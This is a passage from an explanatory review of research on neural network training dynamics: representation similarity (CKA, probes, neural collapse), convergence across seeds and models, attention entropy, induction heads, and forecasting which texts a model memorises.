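CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared overlaps between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. The denominator sets the scale, so that identical representations score 1.

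For example, a layer with two neurons might have activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs, which form the columns of X. The layer in the other network might have a single neuron with activations (1, 1, −1, −1), which form Y. YᵀX is then (4, 0), whose squared norm is 16. XᵀX has 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66, and the norm of YᵀY is 4. The score is 16/(5.66 × 4) ≈ 0.71.

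Doubling the missing neuron's activations lowers the score to 0.24, and halving them raises it to 0.97. Linear CKA therefore mostly compares the directions in which activations vary most. A pattern in which activations vary only slightly can be important to the network's output and still have almost no effect on the score.

CKA doesn't change when all the points are rotated or scaled by the same factor. Some measures from an older family, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), also ignore stretching along individual directions. One reason to ignore stretching is that the next layer's weights can undo it. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores it can't tell representations apart when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and its activations vary in as many directions as there are inputs.

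They also tested the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, while the CCA measures found it between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. The gap was smaller in transformers, where every measure did reasonably well.

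CKA has its own weakness, an upward bias that grows with the number of neurons. Two matrices of unrelated random numbers, each with n rows (inputs) and d columns (neurons), score about d/(n + d) instead of zero, or about 0.5 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons. Real activations vary along far fewer directions than there are neurons, so the bias is usually smaller, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it makes wide networks look more alike than narrow ones. Kornblith and colleagues had found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and some of that similarity may come from this bias.

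### Probes and what they can't show

To find out what a representation contains, which a CKA score doesn't show, researchers train a probe. This is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) helped popularise the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019.

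Probes can confirm a pattern found with a similarity score such as CKA. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times as deep by repeating its layers, its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.9%. CKA showed that more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. The accuracy of probes trained on each layer stopped rising less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding almost nothing.

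A high probe score does not prove that the network learned the property, though. The four inputs from the CKA example can be written as the pairs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). No linear classifier can tell from these pairs alone whether the two numbers are equal. But if the pairs pass through two ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the activations add up to 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe gets every case right. A wide layer with random weights contains many combinations of neurons that work this way, even before training. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes on untrained language networks did strikingly well at grammatical tasks, as long as the probes had plenty of training data.

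A study that follows checkpoints can use the one at step 0, an untrained network, as a baseline. Only improvement over the probe's score at step 0 can be due to training. Another check is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe that does almost as well on random labels as on real ones is memorising words rather than finding structure in the activations.

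A layer computes its activations from the input, so it can't hold information that the input lacks. A real rise in a probe's score therefore means that the information has become easier to extract. It doesn't show that the network uses the information. Researchers can test that only by changing the activations and watching the output, much as Nanda's group did when they deleted frequencies. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, can find different features when they start from different random seeds.

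### What a network learns first

Similarity measures can also compare a network with its own earlier checkpoints. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) used a version of CCA to compare each layer during training with the layers of the finished network. In two image classifiers, the layers nearest the input reached their final form first and the layers above generally followed in order, except for the very top ones.

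SVCCA did badly in Kornblith and colleagues' test, but that test involved matching layers between separately trained networks, which is harder than comparing a network with earlier versions of itself. Raghu and colleagues also intervened in training by freezing the layers one after another, from the bottom up, and updating only the rest. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new pictures. If the lower layers had still needed to learn something important, freezing them should have reduced accuracy.

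The early layers also depend less on the task. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The two groups had similar early layers but different later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to either group, so the similarity in the early layers came from training and not only from the shared design.

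Language models tend to learn grammar before subject matter. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez (2019) used SVCCA to compare a language model's representations during training with those of networks trained to label parts of speech, word meanings or topics. The model's representations came to reflect parts of speech earlier than topic. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer.

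During training, the predictions of language models also first match the frequencies of single words and then those of longer and longer sequences, as Tyler Chang's comparison with n-gram models showed. James Michaelov and co-authors (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They found the same stages in transformers and in Mamba and RWKV, two designs that work differently, so attention is unlikely to be the cause. The order fits the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first, but nobody has derived a language model's stages from equations like theirs.

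These stages describe the network's outputs. The one sign of similar stages inside the network comes from Li and co-authors (2025), cited in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025). Li and co-authors tracked the effective rank of the representations, which is roughly the number of directions the activations substantially use, and found that it also went through distinct phases.

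### Neural collapse

Training can keep changing the last layer of a classifier after the classifier gets every training example right. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this change in 2020, after training three kinds of network on seven image datasets, and called it neural collapse. The activations just before the output at first form a loose cloud for each class, then shrink towards a single point per class, so that all the training images of dogs, for example, end up with nearly the same representation.

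The class averages also move into a regular arrangement. Subtract the overall average from each, and they all have the same length and stand at the same angle to one another. The angle follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are C classes with averages of length r, and that the cosine between any two is c. The averages add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well:

Cr² + C(C − 1)r²c = 0, which gives c = −1/(C − 1).

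With two classes, the class averages point in opposite directions. With three, they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with ten, each pair is about 96 degrees apart. No other arrangement of equal-length vectors keeps every pair this far apart. The output weights for each class line up with that class's average, and the network comes to output the class whose average is nearest to the input's representation.

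Collapse appears late in training because the network can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss after it gets every training answer right, by separating the classes more cleanly. A convenient signal of collapse is the ratio of the spread of activations within classes to the spread between class averages. This ratio falls towards zero as the network collapses.

If two networks have fully collapsed on the same classes, their last-layer activations for the training examples have a CKA of exactly 1, because the labels alone fix the arrangement. The rest of the two networks may have little in common. Kornblith and colleagues saw something close to this before the phenomenon had a name. In the last hidden layer of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the part of the representation that both networks shared had about ten dimensions, one for each class. (A full collapse would need nine.)

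Collapse isn't a sign that a network will do well on new data. In 2021, Zhihui Zhu and co-authors observed it in large networks trained on random labels, where there is nothing general to learn. Typical language models can't reach the exact form of collapse, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need at least 49,999 dimensions and these models have a few thousand. But Robert Wu and Vardan Papyan reported in 2024 that language models get closer to some of the same properties as they get larger.

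### Do different seeds follow one path?

Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of PolyPythias runs covered five seeds at each of the five model sizes. It used the models' predictions and not their representations. At each of 4,662 places in a text, two models p and q assign probabilities to every possible next token s, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much they disagree:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s)).

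It is zero when the predictions are the same. Averaged over pairs of seeds and places in the text, it showed four phases.

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | The models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | hardly changes | almost equal probability for every token |
| 16–256 | rises sharply | approach plain word frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | falls sharply | begin to depend on the preceding words |
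| 2,000 onwards | rises slowly, faster in larger models | improve with more context |

The boundaries are approximate, since each checkpoint they used came at about twice the step of the one before.

Agreement surprisingly fell while every model was improving, and a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right probabilities for three words are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Two models that know only word frequencies both give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. They agree perfectly, and each diverges from the right probabilities by 0.83. Later, both have learned to use the context but make different mistakes with it. One gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Each now diverges from the right probabilities by only 0.12, but they diverge from each other by 0.44.

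Model size clearly affected the last phase, and the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds converged for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but for rare words they finished further apart than before training.

The last two phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs, which predict missing words instead of the next one. The released MultiBERT checkpoints skip from step 0 to step 20,000, so they can't be used to check for the first two. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning rate was still rising during the early steps, when the changes were fastest, and that this may have affected their results.

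Similar outputs are weak evidence that two models have similar internal representations. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cite two studies from 2025 in which models behaved alike although their representations did not match. The random seed can matter more around the point where a new capability emerges. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which runs near such a point fell into clusters that generalised differently and relied on different internal mechanisms. So the broad phases of training seem to occur in the same order across seeds, but the mechanisms a run ends up with may differ.

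### Do large models converge on one representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much bolder proposal that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design and some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall. They found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another, and that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

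Researchers compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used the vision model's representations to find the ten nearest images, and the language model's representations to find the ten captions nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement, one vision model and one language model scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten on average.

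Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that the evidence for convergence depends on the similarity measure. Wide models score higher on CKA by chance, as described above. Deep models gain a further advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With 12 and 24 layers there are 288 pairs, and the highest of 288 chance results is likely to be higher than the highest of 50. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions many times and recorded the highest score from each shuffle. If chance rarely gives more than τ, a raw score s becomes

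(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. With τ = 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall layout or on exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

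Two later papers dispute that conclusion in different ways. CKA differs from nearest-neighbour comparison in two respects: it compares the overall layout rather than local neighbourhoods, and it uses numerical distances, which a list of neighbours leaves out. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences. The researchers joined all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap grew with the models' ability even after Gröger's correction. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to match, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. On their account, the important distinction is between which inputs belong together and exactly how far apart they are.

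Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind, so the tree is a poor test of the overall layout. They also question the correction, which turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85) for the LLaMA models. They trace this reversal to correcting the highest score over all layers. When they compared models at a fixed depth and prepared the activations as Huh's group had, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether overall layouts converge.

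Koepke and colleagues raised a more basic problem, the small number of images. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. With millions of pictures, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. They conclude that images and text share coarse categories but little fine detail.

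Shi and colleagues object that part of the drop is expected, because the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. That is true, but Koepke and colleagues found no comparable drop between two vision models or between two language models, so the larger collection must have exposed a real difference between images and text.

They also found that the link with ability levelled off in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. When they used those captions, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, across 21 language models. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people, and still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a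 tenth of their length. Agreement had no significant link with mathematics scores, which suggests that the models share knowledge of what things are like more than an ability to reason. Agreement remained limited even on good captions, where the best pairs of vision and language models scored a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

Language models don't fully agree among themselves either. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the distances between sentences in 16 of them. The rank correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Some of that gap is expected, because small errors easily reorder nearly equal distances. The models agreed more on the overall layout than on the neighbours. This is compatible with Gröger's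 result, which seems to point the other way, because Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree, while Gröger and colleagues measured whether agreement grows with ability.

All these comparisons use finished models, so they are indirect evidence about training. A study that applied the same measures to checkpoints would also need to correct for chance at each one, because the number of directions that activations occupy changes as a network learns.

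Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right about the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claims that representations share a structure, that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it captures the fundamental nature of reality. It rejects only the last. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Huh and colleagues themselves accept that models that learn from different senses may never have enough information in common to represent the world identically, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

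## What do attention patterns show?

In a transformer, attention heads move information from one word of a text to another. Representations show how the network encodes each input but not this movement, which researchers can study by recording how much each head draws on every earlier word. They use some of these records to watch for unstable training and others to find out when a head starts performing a particular task.

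### From scores to shares

At each position i in a text, a head multiplies the activations by three weight matrices to produce a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the query with the key of that position and of every earlier position j. Each comparison gives a score,

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

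a_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_m e^(s_im).

The head's output at position i is the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its share.

Attention entropy measures how evenly the head spreads these shares:

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij.

If four positions each get 0.25 of the attention, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one position gets 0.97 and the other three get 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the positions in use, which is 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The maximum entropy grows with the length of the text, reaching 6.9 for 1,000 positions, so entropies are only comparable at the same length.

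Low entropy can mean that a head attends to the one relevant word, or that it is an attention sink, which gives most of its attention to the first token of any text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three language models that use about a billion weights per token. By the end of training, between 58% and 81% of their heads were sinks. In one of them, OLMo 1B, the proportion rose from 7% to 70% between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Average entropy would probably fall steeply over such a stretch, even if nothing was going wrong.

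Developers also log the largest score before the softmax, which can't be recovered from the shares. Adding the same number to every score leaves the shares unchanged, so four scores of 100 give the same even split as four scores of 0. The gaps between scores determine the entropy. In the example above, the score behind the 0.97 share is 4.57 higher than the others. Doubling every score doubles that gap and lowers the entropy from 0.17 to about 0.003.

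### Runaway scores and unstable runs

A score is a product of query weights and key weights, so if both grow tenfold, the score grows a hundredfold. This is risky for the same reason as in the two-weight network, where the loss is sharply curved when one factor is large.

Large gaps between scores also make it hard for training to correct a head. The slope of a share a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.19 for a share of 0.25 and 0.03 for a share of 0.97, and falls to 0.0003 once the scores have doubled. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the wrong word therefore receives almost no gradient through its scores.

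Shuangfei Zhai and co-authors at Apple described the resulting failure in 2023 and named it entropy collapse. They tracked the entropy of attention heads during training and found that very low entropy coincided with a loss that oscillated or diverged. They also proved a lower bound on the entropy that falls exponentially as the largest singular value of the score matrix grows. To prevent the collapse, they divided each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplied it by a single learned number, which keeps the matrix from growing unchecked. This let them train image transformers without several of the usual safeguards, including a gradual warm-up of the learning rate. But the method restrains weight matrices throughout the network, not only those that produce the scores, so its success does not prove that low entropy caused the instability.

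In very large runs, developers have acted on the scores directly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and described the method in its 2025 technical report. In a smaller trial with an optimiser called Muon, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. For the full run, the engineers set a ceiling of 100. Whenever a head's largest score S exceeded the ceiling, they shrank that head's query and key weights after the update, leaving heads below the ceiling unchanged. The simplest version of the method multiplies both sets of weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, this halves each weight and brings the score back to 100.

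Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest attention score reached the clipping ceiling early, stayed there for roughly the first 30% of the run, and then fell without further clipping. Moonshot did not report an equally large run without the ceiling, so it is unclear how many spikes the method prevented. Still, this is a rare case of developers using an internal signal to correct a frontier-scale model automatically during training.

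A common alternative is to normalise queries and keys before comparing them. If every query and key has length √d, no score can exceed √d, which is about 11 for d = 128. Learned scale factors can raise this limit. Moonshot could not use this method because Kimi K2's attention design does not compute full keys during inference.

### Induction heads

To test whether a head has a certain function, researchers give the model a text where a head with that function should attend to a known position, then measure the share of attention that goes there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. From the second round on, a head that continues patterns should attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The head's prefix-matching score is the average share of attention it gives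 to those positions. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on phrases it remembers from training.

An induction head is one that scores highly on this test and also raises the predicted probability of the token it attends to. It completes the sequence A B … A with B. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely.

This takes two heads in different layers. At the second A, the later head has to find B, but the token B itself doesn't match a query for A. An earlier head must first copy information from each token to the one after it, so that the position of B also encodes that A came before. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise explains that one layer isn't enough because B and the second A initially have no information in common.

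Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers at many points in training. They also measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to make better predictions, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. Single-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

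Changes in individual predictions fit this account. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" after it had appeared once. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The abrupt change did not need an abrupt change in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to an induction head and found them spread evenly over the run. When the experimenters placed influential examples from earlier or later stages in the window where the head was forming, those examples worked about as well as the originals. The two-layer linear network also learned suddenly from steady input, because each layer's progress depended on the other's. An induction head similarly depends on two parts that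 are of little use for this task separately, though this is only an analogy.

### Moving the transition and removing the heads

A common cause could explain why induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would have made induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. The evidence on timing was also coarse for the largest models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

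They therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In the "smeared key" version, each key is a mixture of its own token's key and the previous token's:

k_j ← σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_{j−1}.

Each head learns its own number α, which σ here maps to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at B is nearly the same as A's ordinary key, so the second A can attend to B without relying on an earlier layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models might acquire it sooner, and both happened.

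The group also removed heads from trained models one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. For most other heads, removal raised the measured in-context learning score, apparently because it worsened the model's ordinary predictions and left more room for context to improve them. The group did not remove heads from the largest models because that would have taken too much computation.

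Olsson and colleagues consider the removals by far their strongest evidence. They are the strongest evidence of what a trained model uses, but changing when the mechanism forms is a stronger test of why an ability appears during training. Removal has the same weaknesses here as with selective neurons, since other heads may do the same job and the test can't show what the network needed in order to learn. Removal can also do damage merely because the trained network handles the change badly, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. A change made before training gives the network the whole run to adapt, and it leads to a prediction about timing that could easily have failed.

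The smeared-key test also has a weakness, because smearing makes any pair of neighbouring tokens easier to match, which might help other skills too. Its effect was also smaller in deeper models, which can form induction heads without smeared keys. Olsson's group rates the test as weak evidence about large models.

### In-context learning after the transition

Later work has found that the heads involved in induction change a good deal, even though the score stays flat after 5 billion tokens. Xu screened every head at ten checkpoints in each of the three models. All three had induction heads within about the first 2% of training, well before most of their heads had become sinks. But of the heads that passed the test either when the ability first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had lost the pattern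 almost completely by the end. OLMo, by contrast, gained induction heads but lost none.

The ability itself can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters. To separate the two strategies, the researchers tested the network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works, and on sequences without a matching image, where only memory works.

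Copying came first, but with much longer training it faded and memory slowly took over, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked. Deeper networks also lost the ability to copy. Having more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Singh and colleagues call the decline the opposite of grokking, because the network loses the more general method. In their data, however, either strategy was sufficient. The result shows that in-context learning can fade, but it doesn't show that it will in a commercial language model, because ordinary text constantly contains new names and phrases that no model could have memorised.

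Another challenge concerns what induction heads contribute in large models. In-context learning often means few-shot learning, where the model sees several worked examples of a task in its prompt and applies the same rule to a new case. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact description of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so the examples no longer made sense. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more likely the model became to give the correct answer.

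The tests covered 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads hardly overlapped, but heads of one kind usually scored fairly high on the measure for the other. A simple removal test could therefore attribute to one kind an effect that came from the other. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads lowered accuracy much more.

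This is consistent with the earlier result, because the two groups measured different things. In models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads affected the difference in loss between early and late tokens more than function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues chose that measure because it covers all text, not just selected tasks. Their broader suggestion that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models now looks doubtful for few-shot tasks.

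The two kinds of head may also be linked through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which declined as their new function developed. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They suspect that induction helps the more complex mechanism develop, but they did not test this by blocking induction heads during training.

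The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads may also depend on a model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training or run the same layers several times. Removing induction heads reduced these models' few-shot performance more than it reduced a conventional model's, even with the top function-vector heads left in place.

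### Syntactic attention before grammar

Chen and colleagues blocked an attention pattern while training BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the words on both sides. Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. They measured this specialisation by using the attention shares to guess which word each word is grammatically attached to, and counting how often the guess was right. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair.

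In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammatical ability began to rise sharply only afterwards. Because the attention pattern came first, good performance on the test cannot have produced it, but something else could have caused both.

To test for cause, the researchers added a term to the loss:

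total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table shows results averaged over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language tests taken after fine-tuning.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
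| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, the models' grammatical ability never rose sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar, and Biderman's group cites the study as showing that internal structure leads to grammatical rules. The scores support a more modest claim, because the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance (0.5) on BLiMP. The penalty also discourages the model from using the words that carry grammatical information, so some of the damage may come from losing access to those words, whether or not specialised heads are needed to read them.

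Encouraging syntactic attention left the BLiMP score unchanged and worsened every other measure. Among ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with ability. Brief suppression lowered the loss slightly, though the advantage was no longer significant with longer training. The researchers think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which suppressed models begin to learn at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty on syntactic attention during that change produced the worst models. Lifting it later did less harm, but syntactic attention no longer rose suddenly. This dependence on timing would be hard to find by studying only finished models.

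### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

The word "lamb" means one thing in "marinated lamb" and another in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used 504 pairs of such sentences to study how Pythia models learn to tell the senses apart. People had rated how closely related the two uses in each pair were, and the researchers measured the distance between the model's two representations of the word. At the end of training, the distances in the smallest model, with 14 million weights, explained 15% of the variation in human ratings, and those in the model with 410 million weights explained 52%. Individual people's ratings reach 64% on the same scale.

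Performance changed sharply at around steps 1,000 and 2,000. To find heads that might be responsible, Rivière and Trott recorded each head's attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, and looked for heads whose attention rose and fell with performance across checkpoints. In the smallest model, two heads in the third layer stood out. By the end of training, one of them had an average attention of 0.76 to the word that settles the meaning.

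In these sentences the deciding word always comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would get the same high score. The researchers therefore put extra words in between (as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere") or used a verb to settle the noun's meaning. The heads in the smallest model did poorly on these sentences. Several in the larger model still attended to the deciding word, which suggests that they respond to more than its position.

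They also removed the candidate heads at each checkpoint and compared the effect with that of removing random heads. Early in training, removal made no difference, because the model could not yet distinguish the senses. Later it reduced performance, more clearly in the small model than in the large one, where Trott reports considerable redundancy among heads. Repeating the removal across checkpoints gives better evidence than testing only the finished model, because it shows the heads becoming useful as the skill develops. But showing that the skill could not have developed without them would take an experiment like Chen's.

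### Why matching curves are weak evidence

In the Pythia models, induction heads appear near step 1,000, about when few-shot accuracy starts to improve and the models begin to separate word senses. Because so much changes at once, almost any head that changes then will match the timing of almost any skill that starts then, which can be misleading. For example, few-shot accuracy rises as induction heads appear, but removing those heads from the larger finished models barely affects it.

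Attention shares also don't fully show what a head does. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share, so a token with a share of 0.97 contributes almost nothing if its value is close to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a long debate over whether attention can explain a model's behaviour at all, and Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disguised the attention weights without harming performance.

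A head can also fail a pattern test when the model still needs it. Xu removed groups of heads that had once been induction heads but no longer passed the test. Those that had turned into attention sinks no longer mattered to the task. Others had come to attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it, and the model still needed them to complete the sequence.

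## Can signals recorded during training predict or change its outcome?

The researchers who matched attention heads to new skills already knew when each skill had appeared, so their evidence is retrospective. Prospective evidence requires a prediction made before anyone knows the outcome. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective.

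### Why most warning signs come from hindsight

Researchers usually find progress measures by analyzing a network after it has finished training, as in the grokking research. Most outside researchers also work with published checkpoints from runs that ended long ago. A real forecast requires a prediction recorded before the run ends and a rule for judging whether it was correct, and one large run can cost millions of dollars.

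Looking back only from failures also hides false alarms. Suppose a signal jumps shortly before each of ten failures, but also jumps in 50 of 1,000 stretches of training where nothing goes wrong. A researcher who examined only the failures would see a jump before every one. But an engineer who treated each jump as an alarm during a new run should expect only about one in six to precede a failure, because only 10 of the 60 recorded jumps did.

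Some internal changes come early enough to serve as warnings. Nicolas Zucchet and co-authors found in 2025 that attention circuits for recalling facts form while a model's factual knowledge is still on a plateau. In BERT, syntactic attention also rose before grammatical ability did. But nobody has used either signal to predict an improvement before it happened, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the same is true of the local learning coefficient.

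Most forecasting studies fall between the two kinds of evidence. Researchers build a forecast from small or partly trained models, then check it against larger models that already exist. The forecast does not use the larger models' results, although the people who designed the method may have seen them.

### Which texts will a model memorise?

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* tests whether a model that takes less compute to train can show in advance which texts a large model will memorise. An engineer might need this forecast if the training data includes a few texts the large model must not be able to recite, such as medical records. A text counts as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduces the next 32 exactly. The forecast is that the large model, once trained, will memorise the same texts as the model that took less compute.

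Precision and recall measure how good such a forecast is. Precision is the share of the predicted texts that the large model memorised. Recall is the share of all the texts it memorised that the forecast included. Recall matters more here because after a false alarm the engineer throws away a cheap trial model, while after a miss they pay for the full run and get a model that leaks the text.

The table shows forecasts for the Pythia model with 12 billion weights. The compute shares follow from the usual rule that training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens.

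| Predictor | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion weights, fully trained | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 12 billion weights, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 6.9 billion weights, fully trained | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 12 billion weights, middle checkpoint | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 12 billion weights, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

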